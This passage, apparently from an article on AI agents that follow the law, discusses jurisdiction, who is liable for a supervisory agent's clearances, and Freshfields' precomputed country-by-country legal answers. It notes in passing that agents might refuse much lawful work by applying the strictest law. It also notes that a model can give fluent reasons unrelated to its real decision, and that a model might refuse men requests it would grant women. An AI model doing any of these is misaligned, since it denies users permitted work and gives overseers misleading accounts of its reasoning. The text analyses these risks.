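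The answer can also vary by place. An agent might work for a customer in Oregon, where federal courts must follow the Comet ruling, run on a server in Virginia, where they need not, and log in to a website in Germany. If the agent always followed the strictest law that could apply, it would refuse much lawful work. Otherwise it would have to decide which law governs, which can take lawyers weeks. Test scores offer little reassurance here, because most tests of legal AI cover particular jurisdictions.

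If agents closely followed predictions of how courts would rule, a single judge could change the behavior of all of them at once. Law-following shopping agents across Judge Chesney's district might have stopped work on the day she ruled for Amazon and started again in August. O'Keefe and colleagues expect judges with this much influence to come under pressure, and suggest that a panel of randomly chosen district judges from around the country hear disputes over the law governing agents. Such a panel would reduce the effect of one judge's eccentricities, but it would not decide any faster.

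Perfect obedience would not be enough either, because legislators wrote most laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, points out that an action may be harmless when a person takes it and harmful when agents take it at great speed or scale. For example, one shopper checking a small shop's prices does no harm, but ten thousand agents checking them every minute could take its website offline, even if each agent complied with every rule. Better legal reasoning in each agent would not prevent this, so legislators would have to write new rules, such as limits on the combined traffic from one company's agents.

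### Responsibility for a wrong clearance

If a supervisory agent clears another agent's illegal action, the company that used the second agent could still be responsible, because O'Keefe and colleagues do not mean to replace existing liability. Imposing a legal duty on the supervisory agent would not compensate the victim, since it has no money, and it has no license to lose. The company might blame the vendor, which might reply that the company had failed to supply a vital fact. Contracts can settle some of this in advance. Until they do, the legal department should assume that a clearance from software gives the company no defense.

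Insurance would cover part of the cost, and insurers might demand better controls in return. At the workshop, skeptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurance does not appear to have improved companies' practices much.

An investigator would also want to know why the supervisor cleared the action. A model can give fluent reasons that had little to do with its decision, and O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to distinguish an honest attempt to follow the law from a rationalization. One option is to write legal arguments as a graph in which each step links a fact, a rule and a conclusion. Researchers have done this for American trade-secret law and the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights. A lawyer could check each link without knowing what happened inside the model, but the graph would not prove that the model had relied on it.

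Some faults are visible only when many decisions are compared. A model might learn that men commit more violent crimes than women and refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman. It could give a sensible reason, and nobody who read that one refusal would find anything wrong. The company would have to compare refusal rates for men and women making similar requests, which may require sensitive data.

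### Answering for 100 countries in advance

The law firm Freshfields gave software a much smaller role on its platform for Volkswagen's software arm. Lawyers answered legal questions for more than 100 countries in advance, and the software applies their answers, which is a large-scale form of category approval.

Suppose a carmaker needs answers to 20 questions about data from its cars, such as whether it may store drivers' locations abroad. For 100 countries, it needs 2,000 answers. At an hour each, they would take one lawyer about 50 weeks, or ten lawyers five weeks. If a tenth of the answers changed each year, keeping them current would take 200 hours a year. One lawyer could do that alongside other work if someone told her which laws had changed.

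Several objections to law-following agents have less force here. A named lawyer can take responsibility for each answer and write down her reasons, and differences between countries are built in from the start. If an answer is wrong, she can correct it for every later request, but by then the mistake may have affected thousands of drivers, as with any category approval.

The platform can answer only the questions its lawyers thought of. An agent that found a new outside service for analyzing location data would have no entry to consult. A model could help by comparing the proposed action with the questions already answered and referring the action to a lawyer when none fits. The model would still make mistakes, particularly by treating a new situation as a familiar one, but its task would be narrower than judging whether the action was lawful. Each answer the lawyer added would also cover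 later requests of the same kind.
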